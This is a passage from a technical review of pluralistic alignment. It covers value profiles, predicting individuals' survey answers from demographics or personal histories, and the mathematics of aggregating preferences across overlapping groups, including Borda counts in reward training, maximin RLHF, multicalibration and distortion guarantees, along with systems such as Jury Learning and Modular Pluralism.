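Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues proposed describing people by their values, in ordinary language, in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025). One model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a value profile, a short description of the values that could explain those ratings, such as "strong belief in individual liberty". A second model reads the profile and predicts the person's other ratings. The researchers trained this second model on half of the raters and tested it on the rest.

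The baseline was the same model trained with no information about the rater. The researchers measured how much each kind of information reduced its prediction error. Suppose the error is 1.00 with no information, 0.80 with the person's earlier ratings and 0.85 with the profile. The profile then preserves 0.15/0.20, or 75%, of the useful information in the ratings. In the four largest of six datasets, the best profiles preserved more than 70%. (One of the four, ValuePrism, treats abstract values as if they were raters, so it contains no real people.)

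Demographic information usually brought only a small, statistically insignificant improvement. The exception was OpinionQA, the dataset of Pew polls, where demographics predicted answers better than value profiles did. Its demographics included political affiliation, which itself summarizes many opinions. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) similarly reports that demographics helped most with beliefs about religion, politics and science, and added little for sports and entertainment, where a person's earlier statements were more useful.

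The comparison favors value profiles in one respect, because they come from each person's earlier ratings on the same task. Those ratings reflect how strictly the person uses the scale as well as what they value. When Sorensen and colleagues sorted the raters of DICES, the chatbot safety dataset, into two clusters by value profile, one cluster's description mentioned a high tolerance for offensive language and the other's a sensitivity to harm. These descriptions predict safety ratings well, but they might not predict the same people's views on taxes. Religion or party describes people more crudely but applies to more subjects.

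Groups based on values may or may not match familiar ones. On DICES, two value-based clusters preserved 60% of the useful information and predicted ratings better than the raters' country did, and a four-cluster version cut across the demographic groups almost evenly. On OpinionQA, the clusters largely reproduced the division between liberals and conservatives, although the model that wrote the profiles was not given anyone's ideology.

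### Predicting one person's survey answers

Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, used the World Values Survey to test how well models predict individual people's answers across more than 70 countries. They turned 253 questions into statements and asked models which ones a person would choose. For each of 800 people, the models received demographic information, up to 200 of the person's other answers, or both. In one version of the test, the models predicted only the general direction of each answer, and in the other they predicted the exact answer.

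| Method | Correct direction | Correct exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, told nothing about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's answers | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Most common answer among all respondents | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the survey, 200 answers | 74.7% | 60.6% |

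Jiang and colleagues emphasize that GPT-4o gained little from demographics once it had a person's other answers. But those answers were more useful than demographics only for predicting the direction of a response, while demographics were more useful for predicting the exact response. With either kind of information, GPT-4o also did worse than a rule that gives everyone the most common answer, so these results reflect how poorly it used the information more than how useful the information is.

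The trained model is better evidence. It beat always predicting the most common answer by about 10 points on direction and 12 on exact answers. In a separate comparison, a model trained on both kinds of information reached about 68% with demographics and 74% with personal answers, which is about 3 and 9 points above the 65% from predicting the most common answer. Personal histories are therefore more informative, but they contain up to 200 answers, while a demographic profile contains at most 31 facts.

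### Personal preferences and shared norms

Even when a model can predict what someone prefers, its advice may also need to account for other people's expectations. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) presents scenarios in which a personal preference conflicts with a local custom. In one, a guest at a meal in India wants to start eating while the food is hot, but the custom is to wait for the host. There is no correct choice, so the test measures which side a model favors. Llama and GPT-5.4-mini favored personal preferences more often than the other models, while Mistral almost always followed the custom.

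The researchers also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States what they would do in such situations and what would be socially appropriate. Participants agreed least about scenarios set in their own country. This suggests that people who know a culture well see more room for disagreement about its customs, and that it is a mistake to treat "Indian" as a single set of norms.

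However, the researchers measured agreement as the share of people in each demographic group who chose the more popular option, which is higher in small groups. Two people answering at random will average 75% agreement, while a large group answering at random will be close to 50%. If fewer people judged each foreign scenario, agreement about foreign countries would look too high.

Borah and colleagues then compared models' choices with people's, using prompts without a persona as the baseline. Adding the participant's country and demographics did not consistently reduce error. The average error in how often the model allowed the preference fell from 0.278 to 0.217 for OLMo and from 0.188 to 0.146 for Qwen, but rose from 0.092 to 0.128 for DeepSeek. The models were also poor at identifying which scenarios divide people, with a correlation of at most 0.24.

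### The dispute over group labels

The most obvious argument for describing people individually is that it is more accurate. It should also reduce stereotyping, since a model given a user's views on immigration doesn't have to infer them from the user's ethnicity. Sorensen and colleagues add a moral argument. People don't choose the country or economic circumstances they are born into, but they can to some extent choose their values, so it may be more justifiable to represent them by values they endorse.

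Individual description also seems to avoid the problem of combining identities. A Black Republican's answers already reflect a mixture of influences, so a model that learns from them needs no rule for adding "Black" and "Republican". This advantage is weaker for value profiles. A profile might mention both individual liberty and the collective good, and a model asked about compulsory vaccination would have to give one priority. Sorensen and colleagues leave conflicting values within a profile for future work. Prompted models often ignore one of two identities, so they might also ignore one of two values.

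The main practical argument for group labels is that new users have no history. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-4o predicted the direction of people's answers about equally well from 50 earlier answers (60.6%) and from demographics alone (60.3%). Few people would answer 50 questions about their values before using a chatbot. But *Beyond Demographics* found that demographics gave trained models almost no benefit for people outside the training data, so a label helps new users only where it predicts their judgments.

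Groups also have claims that individual preferences do not capture. A religious community may want a model to describe its rituals accurately, and personalizing the model for every member would not correct a wrong description given to outsiders. Customs are similar, because one guest's preference does not change what a host expects.

Finally, measuring unfairness to groups requires knowing who belongs to them. Jiang and colleagues calculated how much each model's accuracy varied across demographic groups. Llama-3.1-70B and one version of GPT-4o had the same overall accuracy, 63.7%, but the variation was 1.94 points for Llama and 2.87 for GPT-4o. A developer without group labels could not detect this difference. However, the measure uses one attribute at a time, so it could still miss poor accuracy for a group defined by several attributes.

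These arguments mostly concern different uses of labels, so they conflict less than they seem to. Wu and Bodhwani consider attributes most defensible when used to define and audit a population, not to assume what its members think. A developer can follow this advice by keeping labels in the evaluation data and out of the prompt. The arguments do conflict over new users, because a model with no other information must either treat them as average or make some use of their groups.

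### Labels people choose and labels models infer

A user who writes "I'm Catholic, what can I cook during Lent?" has chosen to reveal their religion for a particular purpose. If a model instead infers from someone's recipes that they are probably Catholic, that person may not know about the label and so can't correct it. Even the first user has not agreed to every use of the label, and might object if the model later assumed their position on abortion.

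Value profiles have the same weakness when a model infers them. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that people may not want their underlying values exposed, and that different sets of values could explain the same ratings. They suggest letting people write their own profiles or edit the inferred ones. Editing could make predictions less accurate, for example if someone deletes a prejudice that affects their ratings. But a person who wants help living up to their values may prefer the edited profile, so predicting past behavior accurately is not always the right goal.

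Removing demographic labels does not guarantee privacy. The value clusters for OpinionQA revealed who was liberal and who was conservative without any label. Personal histories can also identify people, especially when combined with group labels. In Wang, Shan and Ku's Pew sample, four demographic facts uniquely identified 0.1% of respondents, eight survey answers identified 18%, and the two together identified 90%.

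Data minimization limits personal data to what a purpose requires. By that standard, Wang, Shan and Ku's results justify giving a model the demographic record mainly for comparing groups. But even with the correct record, the models made groups look more alike than they are, and they understated or reversed some differences in attitudes toward government and inequality. The errors were worst for religion and ethnic origin, so people who disclosed some of their most sensitive information would get some of the least accurate portrayals.

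### Starting with the group and learning about the person

A hybrid method first estimates a person's values from their groups, then revises the estimate as evidence about the person arrives. Orlikowski and colleagues accepted in 2023 that group attributes can serve as base rates. Multilevel estimation applies the same idea to small groups, and the hybrid method extends it to individuals.

Suppose an assistant has to estimate whether a new user is strict or relaxed about offensive jokes. Half the population is strict, as are 60% of group A and 70% of group B, and the user belongs to both groups. As before, addition gives a starting estimate of 80% that the user is strict, and averaging gives 65%. Strict people object to 80% of borderline jokes and relaxed people to 30%. The user then sees several borderline jokes and objects to none.

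Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the user is strict by the probability that a strict person would accept the joke, divided by the probability that a relaxed person would. Here that ratio is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. A starting estimate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. After the user accepts one joke, the odds fall to about 1.14 to 1, which is a probability of 53%.

| Jokes accepted | Starting from addition | Starting from averaging | Starting from the population |
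|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 65% | 50% |
| 1 | 53% | 35% | 22% |
| 2 | 25% | 13% | 8% |
| 3 | 9% | 4% | 2% |
| 4 | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The rule for combining groups matters a great deal at first, but soon matters little. The gap between addition and averaging starts at 15 points, rises to 19 after one joke, and is less than 2 by the fourth. This fits the finding that group components added nothing to models that had already learned from individuals' ratings. How identities combine therefore matters most for new users and for subjects on which a user has revealed nothing.

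The calculation assumes that accepting a joke means the same thing in every group. If the jokes use a word that members of group A say affectionately among themselves, a strict member of A might accept them too. Acceptance would then be weaker evidence than the table implies, so the model should revise its estimate less.

Current language models may not make such revisions well. Wang, Shan and Ku gave models a person's eight answers together with a randomly chosen stranger's demographic record. They then sorted the predictions by the person's real groups and by the groups named in the prompt. The differences between groups followed the false labels more than the real ones. Eight answers on other questions leave a lot of uncertainty, so some influence from a label is reasonable, and the test does not show exactly how much the models overused it. Instead of relying on the model's judgment,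 a developer could calculate the starting estimate from survey data and update it with an explicit formula, as in the table.

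## Mathematical results on serving overlapping groups

A developer who knows what every group wants still has to decide how one model should serve them all. Much of the mathematics of pluralistic alignment simplifies this problem by assuming that each person belongs to exactly one group. Some of its results fail when groups overlap, but researchers in algorithmic fairness have developed methods designed for overlapping groups.

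### Averages that count people twice

If each person belongs to exactly one group, the population's opinion is a weighted average of the groups' opinions:

p(population) = w(1) × p(1) + w(2) × p(2) + ...

Here p(1) is the proportion of group 1 who agree with a statement and w(1) is that group's share of the population. Wu and Bodhwani warn that the formula does not work for overlapping groups. The table shows an invented population of 100 people.

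| | People | Number who agree |
|---|---|---|
| Group A only | 40 | 20 |
| Both groups | 20 | 20 |
| Group B only | 40 | 20 |
| Everyone | 100 | 60 |

Each group has 60 members, of whom 40 (67%) agree. With weights of 0.6 and 0.6, the formula gives 80%. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives 67%. Both results are too high because they count twice the 20 people who belong to both groups. Subtracting those people once gives the true figure, 40% + 40% − 20% = 60%. But this correction requires the answers of people in both groups, which are often the hardest to collect.

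A developer might instead give every group an equal vote, to protect small groups. Suppose 80% of city residents and 20% of rural residents support a policy, so the average of the two groups is 50%. If the developer divides city residents into younger and older people, and 80% of each support the policy, the average of the three groups is 60%. The average rises even though nobody has changed their mind, because city residents now have twice the influence of rural residents. Weighting groups by size prevents this but gives small groups little influence.

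Some recent proofs explicitly depend on groups not overlapping. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies how to divide a limited number of preference questions among groups. One step of a proof replaces some of a group's questions with more useful ones, which works because every other group's results stay the same. If some members of the group also belonged to another group, the replacement could make that other group worse off.

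### The Borda count in reward training

Ordinary reward training pools comparisons without using group labels, so each comparison counts once, however many groups the annotator belongs to. But the reward model then has no information about the differences between annotators that explain their choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context and prove that reward training aggregates preferences over it using a voting rule called the Borda count.

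An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to another answer. With unlimited data and answers paired at random, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average value to people, as in an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025). In the example, three equally common types of reader assign these rewards to summaries of different lengths. The last two columns, calculated from the rewards, show how often each summary wins a comparison, first if readers always choose the one they like more, then if they choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

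| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average reward | Wins, reliable choices | Wins, noisy choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 42% | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 67% | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 42% | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. Two of the three types prefer it to the short summary, and two prefer it to the long one. A single comparison shows that type A prefers long summaries to medium ones, but not that this preference is three times as strong as its preference for medium over short.

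Losing this information about intensity can hurt a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college in the United States. Most of its users come from families with high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay. Suppose mentioning the grant makes an answer 1 point worse for 80% of users and 20 points better for the other 20%. Mentioning it improves the answer by 3.2 points on average, but that answer loses 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out.

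Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. The Borda count also depends on which answers the developer includes in the comparisons. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising a third answer's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even though nobody's preferences change.

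The Borda count has some advantages over average reward. A medium summary is a reasonable compromise, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They suggest keeping comparison data but training the reward model to give each answer a range of scores instead of one. When they mixed comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harmlessness, differences between answers explained 0.53 of the variation in scores, down from 0.89 and 0.77 for the two kinds of data separately. A developer can use such a model to detect that people are judging an answer differently, but not to identify the groups that disagree.

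### Maximizing the reward of the worst-off group

One alternative to averaging is maximin, which chooses the model that gives the worst-off group the highest possible reward. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a separate reward model for each group and then solve

maximize, over possible models, the minimum over groups of [group's average reward]

with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. They also prove that a single reward model must fall short for any sufficiently distinctive group, and that their lower bound on the shortfall rises as the group's share of the population falls.

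The experiments used annotators simulated by GPT-4. When the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one, a single reward model correctly predicted 72% of the majority's comparisons but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. For one pair of groups, the maximin model beat the original language model in 57.5% of comparisons for the first group and 60% for the second. The fairest comparison is with a single reward model trained on equal numbers of annotators from each group, because the annotators in the maximin experiment were also evenly divided. Using that reward model gave 56% and 52%, so maximin mainly helped the second group.

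Maximin also avoids both averaging problems above. Splitting a group into two halves with identical preferences doesn't change the minimum, and neither does counting some people in two groups. However, Chakraborty and colleagues assign each annotator to exactly one cluster, so an older Malay woman's comparisons would help estimate only that cluster's rewards, even if she shared views with several clusters.

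A more basic problem is that comparisons do not show which group is worst off. Suppose the estimated rewards are as follows.

| | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4 | 1 |
| Group B | 2 | 3 |
| Lower of the two | 2 | 1 |

Maximin chooses X. Adding 5 to both of group A's rewards would fit the same comparisons equally well, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only gaps between scores. But the lower reward would then be 2 for X and 3 for Y, so maximin would choose Y. The average favors X by one point in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only averages and other weighted sums avoid this problem. A developer using maximin must therefore add an assumption about how to compare one group's satisfaction with another's, for example by measuring how far each group is from its own favorite answer.

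Maximin also does badly when the worst-off group is small, because that group's reward model has little training data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments and found that a minority had to make up about 20% of the annotators before the minority's results approached the majority's. They propose a variant that uses everyone's comparisons to learn features common to all groups, then learns how much weight each group gives each feature. If each answer has 4,096 measured characteristics and people's preferences depend on five underlying traits, a new group needs five weights instead of 4,096. The variant raised win rates by up to 20% over ordinary maximin.

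Sharing features across groups lets estimates for small groups draw on data from larger ones, as multilevel regression does in surveys. It should help most when a minority cares about the same things as other groups but in unusual proportions. If the minority cares about something that hardly matters to anyone else, the shared features may not capture it. Mukherjee and colleagues also assume that groups do not overlap, so they would have to treat an intersectional group as a separate group with its own weights.

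### Single groups can hide their intersections

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an extreme version of the earlier hiring example, in which a system favors all Black men and white women and nobody else. If the four intersectional groups are equally large, the proportions of people it satisfies are:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
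| White | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each of the four groups defined by race or gender alone scores exactly one half, but Black women and white men score zero. Maximin would not fix this if the developer listed only those four groups, because it would rank this system, with a minimum of 0.5, above one that satisfied 49% of every intersectional group.

Guarantees for a single group are weaker for intersectional groups that make up a smaller share of it. Suppose a model satisfies 90% of women. If Black women are half of the women, at most 20% of them can be dissatisfied, but if they are a tenth, all of them could be.

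A developer cannot protect every possible subset of people because, as Kearns and colleagues note, any imperfect system is unfair to the subset it makes mistakes about. Their method therefore protects only groups that a limited set of rules can describe, such as those defined by combinations of race, sex and religion.

With d attributes that a person either has or lacks, there are 2^d possible combinations, but the number of people needed to check them all grows only in proportion to d. The permitted error is a share of the whole population, so the check provides little information about a group smaller than that error. Computation is the larger obstacle, because Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated group is as hard as a learning problem that no efficient method solves in every case. Still, ordinary regression methods were good enough in their experiment on a dataset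 with 18 protected attributes.

### Guarantees for every group on a list

In multi-group learning, a developer lists the groups to protect, which may overlap, and seeks one predictor that does nearly as well for each group as the best simple predictor chosen for that group alone. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, formalized this goal. For every group g on the list, it requires

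error of the predictor on g ≤ lowest error of any benchmark predictor on g + a small allowance

The benchmark predictors could be 1,000 simple rules for guessing which of two answers a person will prefer. The best rule for women may work poorly for older people, so the final predictor usually has to combine several rules.

*Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (Tosh and Hsu, 2021) does this with a list of instructions. The algorithm looks for a group that one of the benchmark rules would serve much better than the current predictor. It then adds an instruction to the top of the list, such as "if the person is over 65, use rule 12", and searches again. If the new instruction makes predictions worse for women, a later one can correct them. The process must end because each instruction reduces the total error. If every group contains at least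 5% of people and each instruction reduces its group's error by at least 10 percentage points, the total error falls by at least half a point each time, so the list can have at most 200 instructions.

A more complex algorithm by Tosh and Hsu needs less data. Its allowance for group g is proportional to

√( log(number of benchmark rules × number of groups) / number of g's members in the data )

The number of members needed from each group grows only logarithmically with the number of groups on the list. The seven attributes in the Pew data define 31 single groups and 105,839 groups in all. With 1,000 benchmark rules, protecting all 105,839 rather than just the 31 would require about 1.8 times as many members of each group for the same allowance.

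But each group still needs enough members in the data. Ignoring the constant in the formula, the allowance would be about 0.19 for a group with 530 respondents and 0.96 for a group with 20. Since the error can't exceed 1, the second guarantee is almost worthless. Multi-group learning prevents a developer from neglecting a group with adequate data, but it doesn't supply the opinions of groups that nobody has surveyed.

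**Multicalibration** applies a similar idea to probabilities. A predictor is calibrated if, among the people it gives a 70% chance of preferring an answer, about 70% do prefer it. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) requires calibration within every group on a list, even when the groups overlap.

A predictor can be calibrated for a group as a whole and still be wrong about its subgroups. Suppose 90% of a church's younger members and 10% of its older members prefer an answer, and the two groups are the same size. A predictor that gives everyone in the church a 50% chance of preferring it is calibrated for the church. If the list of groups also includes the church's younger members, that predictor fails and the developer has to correct it. The algorithm repeatedly finds a group and a predicted value for which the predictions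 are wrong on average, and shifts those predictions toward the truth. Protecting groups this way reduces accuracy only slightly, since it adds at most six times the permitted calibration error to the predictor's average squared error.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes how much data multicalibration needs. For ordinary calibration, the number of people needed is roughly proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. For multicalibration, it is roughly proportional to 1/ε³ if the list of groups can grow as ε shrinks. Reducing the error to a tenth therefore takes about 1,000 times as much data instead of 100 times. If the list is fixed, the rate is again 1/ε² because the developer can estimate each combination of memberships separately, but ten groups can produce 1,024 combinations.

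Groups that don't overlap can also make the problem harder if membership depends on the predictions themselves. For predictions made one at a time, *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves a similar gap using just three such groups.

The paper on sample complexity weights each group's error by the group's share of the population. The weighted error for a group with 1% of the population can therefore be at most 0.01, even if every prediction about it is wrong. A developer who wants to protect such a group has to set the permitted error well below 0.01.

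### Predicting preferences and choosing answers

Accurate predictions for different groups, such as older people, Malay people and women, can't conflict, because they describe the same people. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues observe that the true probabilities are calibrated for every possible group, so a predictor close enough to the truth would meet the calibration requirement for all of them.

When one policy must serve everyone, groups can conflict even if the developer knows exactly what each person wants. Suppose half of users want only answer X and the other half want only answer Y. A model that gives everyone X with probability q and Y otherwise satisfies a proportion q of the first group and 1 − q of the second, so it satisfies no more than half of at least one group. This conflict matters when a developer has to decide, for example, whether a chatbot will discuss a subject at all.

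When two halves of a population prefer different answers, a model that knows users' groups and may answer them differently can satisfy everyone by giving each half the answer it prefers. Overlap between groups doesn't bring the conflict back, because the model could give each intersectional group the answer that suits it best on average, and every larger group would then do at least as well as under any single answer. The practical difficulty is learning what suits each intersectional group. Some conflict also remains because people within an intersectional group, such as older Malay women, disagree with one another.

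### A welfare guarantee for overlapping groups

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) prove a guarantee for this kind of model with groups that may overlap. They assume that the developer lists the groups in advance and knows each user's memberships during both training and use. Their setting has one prompt with a fixed set of possible answers, and each user in the training data compares one pair of them.

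They measure success by distortion, which compares a model with the best that a group could get from a single policy:

distortion = group's average satisfaction under its best fixed policy / its average satisfaction under the model

A distortion of 1 means the model does as well as the group's best fixed policy, which gives everyone the same answer or the same random mix of answers. A distortion of 2 means the model provides half as much satisfaction. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) introduced this measure to alignment for a whole population. The paper found the lowest possible worst-case distortion and proved that Nash learning from human feedback achieves it. This method looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average in direct comparisons. Ordinary reward training did worse in the paper's analysis, although Brodkey and colleagues cite a 2026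 result by Oko and colleagues that limiting extreme rewards removes most of the difference.

Brodkey and colleagues' main theorem extends the same bound to every group on the list simultaneously. As the amount of data grows, each group's distortion is at most

(β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

where β measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. Satisfaction runs from 0 to 1.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Bound on distortion |
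|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.00 |

The bound gets worse as people choose more reliably, because how often they choose inconsistently shows how strongly they prefer an answer. At β = 1, someone who prefers an answer by 0.1 chooses it 52% of the time, and someone who prefers it by 1 chooses it 73% of the time. If everybody always chose their preferred answer, these two people's choices would be identical.

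No method can improve on this bound in the worst case, where knowing people's memberships doesn't help predict their preferences. When a group's members mostly agree, a second theorem can give a much lower bound. Suppose β is 4, a group's members would average 0.85 if each received their personal favorite, and the group's best fixed policy gives them an average of 0.80. With enough data, the second theorem limits the group's distortion to about 1.07 instead of 2.07.

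Training a separate policy for each group doesn't determine which single answer a person in several groups should receive. Training one for each intersectional group could require up to 2^K policies for K groups. Brodkey and colleagues instead keep one policy per group and mix the policies of all the groups a user belongs to. Suppose the policies for older people, Malay people and women would give answer X with probabilities 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5, and their current weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An older Malay woman would then receive X with probability (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.62. After she compares two answers, the algorithm updates all three policies and gives more weight to those that would have done better than the mixture. The final model averages the mixtures from every round of training.

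This is a form of averaging, with weights learned from people's choices. If older Malay women want an answer that none of the three larger groups favors, the method is not guaranteed to find it. The developer can solve this by adding older Malay women to the list of groups, and the data needed grow only with the logarithm of the list's length. *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (2026) analyzes overlapping groups in a similar way for recommendation systems. Both works allow a group that contains everyone, which Brodkey and colleagues use to extend their guarantee to the whole population.

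The welfare theorem assumes that everyone's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the same β, so it does not apply as stated if one group answers more carelessly than another. With four answers, six groups and the settings used in the paper's experiments, the theorem's formula also requires about 190,000 comparisons from a group's members to guarantee with 95% confidence that no fixed policy beats the model by more than 55% to 45% among them. This guarantee covers only one prompt, while a chatbot receives many different ones.

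The method worked with far fewer comparisons in practice. Brodkey and colleagues took ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people and simulated one comparison per person. They tested the method on six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning.

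However, choosing a coffee at random achieved 1.12, so most of the advantage over Nash learning came from avoiding a policy that suited the majority but served some groups badly. In a second study, the method did much better than random choice, by 1.07 to 1.74, but the ratings came from a language model playing invented people, and two of the six answers were factually wrong. Every group in the coffee study except the whole sample was defined by a single characteristic, so its results don't show how well the method serves an intersectional group, such as older women with children, whether or not the developer lists it.

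## Systems built from the feedback of different groups

The guarantees for overlapping groups assume that a developer already has a list of groups and useful feedback from each. Designers of working systems also have to decide whose feedback to collect, how to handle disagreement and which answers to show people. These choices largely determine how a system treats someone who belongs to several groups.

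### Juries of simulated raters

*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) describes an early system that lets a developer choose whose judgments a classifier follows. Developers usually train a classifier for toxic comments on the label that most raters chose. This system instead predicts how each rater in the dataset would judge a new comment. The developer fills the 12 seats of a simulated jury by specifying one or more characteristics for each juror, such as "woman" or "Black LGBTQ+ woman". The system repeatedly draws juries from the raters who match, averages the predicted scores within each jury, and reports the median of those averages.

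The researchers used a dataset of 107,620 social media comments. Five people had scored each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The table shows how far the scores predicted for individual raters were from the scores they actually gave.

| Information the model used | Average error |
|---|---|
| The comment | 0.90 |
| The comment and the rater's groups | 0.81 |
| The comment, the rater's groups and the individual rater | 0.61 |

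Group labels account for 0.09 of the improvement, and knowing the individual accounts for another 0.20. This fits the later finding that group labels add little when a record of the person's own judgments is available.

Jury learning needs no rule for combining identities, because each juror simulates one real person who has all the characteristics specified for that seat. But if the developer specifies only one characteristic per seat, chance determines how many jurors belong to more than one group. Suppose half of the raters are women, a tenth are Black, and race and gender are unrelated. On average, a jury with six seats for women and six for Black people will have nine women and between six and seven Black jurors, but fewer than four Black women. To guarantee six Black women, the developer has to specify both characteristics for six of the seats.

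The dataset may not contain enough people who belong to a particular combination of groups. The test data used by Gordon and colleagues included 424 Hispanic raters but only 54 Hispanic conservative men. Most raters had scored only about 20 comments, so the model also uses scores from similar raters. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that this can erase unusual intersectional perspectives.

The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and analyzed 16 of them. On average, about four of the 12 jurors had at least two characteristics outside the most common categories, such as being Black and nonbinary. An average of 4% of the specified jurors had to be dropped because the dataset had too few people with the requested combination. The resulting juries reversed 13.6% of an ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that divided the raters. Whether a reversal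 is a correction depends on who should be on the jury.

Averaging also lets a minority with strong views prevail. A comment counts as toxic if its average score is 1 or more, so three jurors who give it 4 can outweigh nine who give it 0, though they would lose a majority vote. Unlike the comparisons used in ordinary reward training, these scores reflect how strongly people feel, but they also depend on how each person uses the scale.

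### Consulting a model for each community

A second early design represents communities rather than individuals. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned six small models on news or social media posts from the political left, center and right. Each small model comments on a user's question, and a large model then uses the comments in one of three ways. These correspond to the three forms of pluralism and differ in how they treat a person who belongs to several communities.

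| Form of pluralism | How the large model uses the comments | Effect for a person in several communities |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Summarizes all of them | The answer may include every community's view but doesn't combine them |
| Steerable | Picks the comment that best fits a stated attribute | One community dominates |
| Distributional | Predicts answers from each comment separately and takes a weighted average | The communities' views are averaged |

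The system did better than the alternatives in all three modes. On average, it increased the share of relevant values covered in answers by 68.5%. In the steerable mode, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters matched a group's most common answer to Pew questions 50.8% of the time, compared with 45.6% for the best alternative. ChatGPT's score rose from 53.1% to 56.4%. The gains were largest for political parties, as we would expect from community models trained on political text. In the distributional mode, the distance from real national survey results fell by 14.9%.

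Even the Overton mode leaves out a lot, as the final answers reflected only about half of the community models' comments.

The other two modes use rules that fit the survey evidence poorly. Suppose a developer adds a model for Black Americans, and a user wants the likely opinion of Black Republicans. The steerable mode would follow one group and the distributional mode would take an average, whereas the shifts in opinion associated with each group roughly add together in reality. The developer could instead start with an estimate for the whole population and add each community's shift from it, but this would also add any errors in the community models.

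Feng and colleagues tested steering with one attribute at a time, and note that intersectional communities could bring new challenges and opportunities. One opportunity is to train another small model for such a community. When they added a model trained on Asian or African cultural material, the system's distance from survey results in two countries on the relevant continent fell by 5.2% and 6.7%. But each new model needs a body of text that represents its community, and some intersectional groups, such as older Malay women, may not have their own newspapers and forums as conservatives do.

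### Training on each group's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of training models on ratings from different groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. An uncensored model had written the answers, so many were offensive.

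Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives rated them 27% higher on this measure than liberals did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than the ratings themselves. The regression included no interactions between characteristics, so it cannot show whether Black women's ratings differed from what race and gender separately predict.

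The researchers then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings of one group at a time. GPT-4o-mini scored the results. The table shows the average difference between models trained on each pair of groups.

| Groups compared | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
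| White minus Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

Each group was defined by a single trait, so a Black conservative man's ratings could help train a model for men, a model for conservatives and a model for Black people, but no model represented Black conservative men. If every ethnic group had the same mix of political views, the study would have included about 26 Black people who called themselves conservative or rather conservative, and they would have given only about 130 ratings of each quality.

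The lower scores for models trained on Black participants' ratings do not show that these models served Black people worse. Black participants had found the original answers more emotionally aware, so training on their ratings may have changed the models less. GPT-4o-mini then judged every model by a single standard. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but members of each group did not judge the model trained on their ratings.

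Zhao and colleagues measured more directly whether training teaches a model a particular group's opinions. They tested their 13 group models on new questions where the groups' most common answers differed. The most effective training method raised the rate at which a model chose its own group's answer from 29.1% to 40.6%, while naming the group in the prompt raised it only to 30.2%. The same training method slightly lowered the rate at which a model chose other groups' answers, from 29.1% to 28.0%, so the models had not simply learned generally popular answers.

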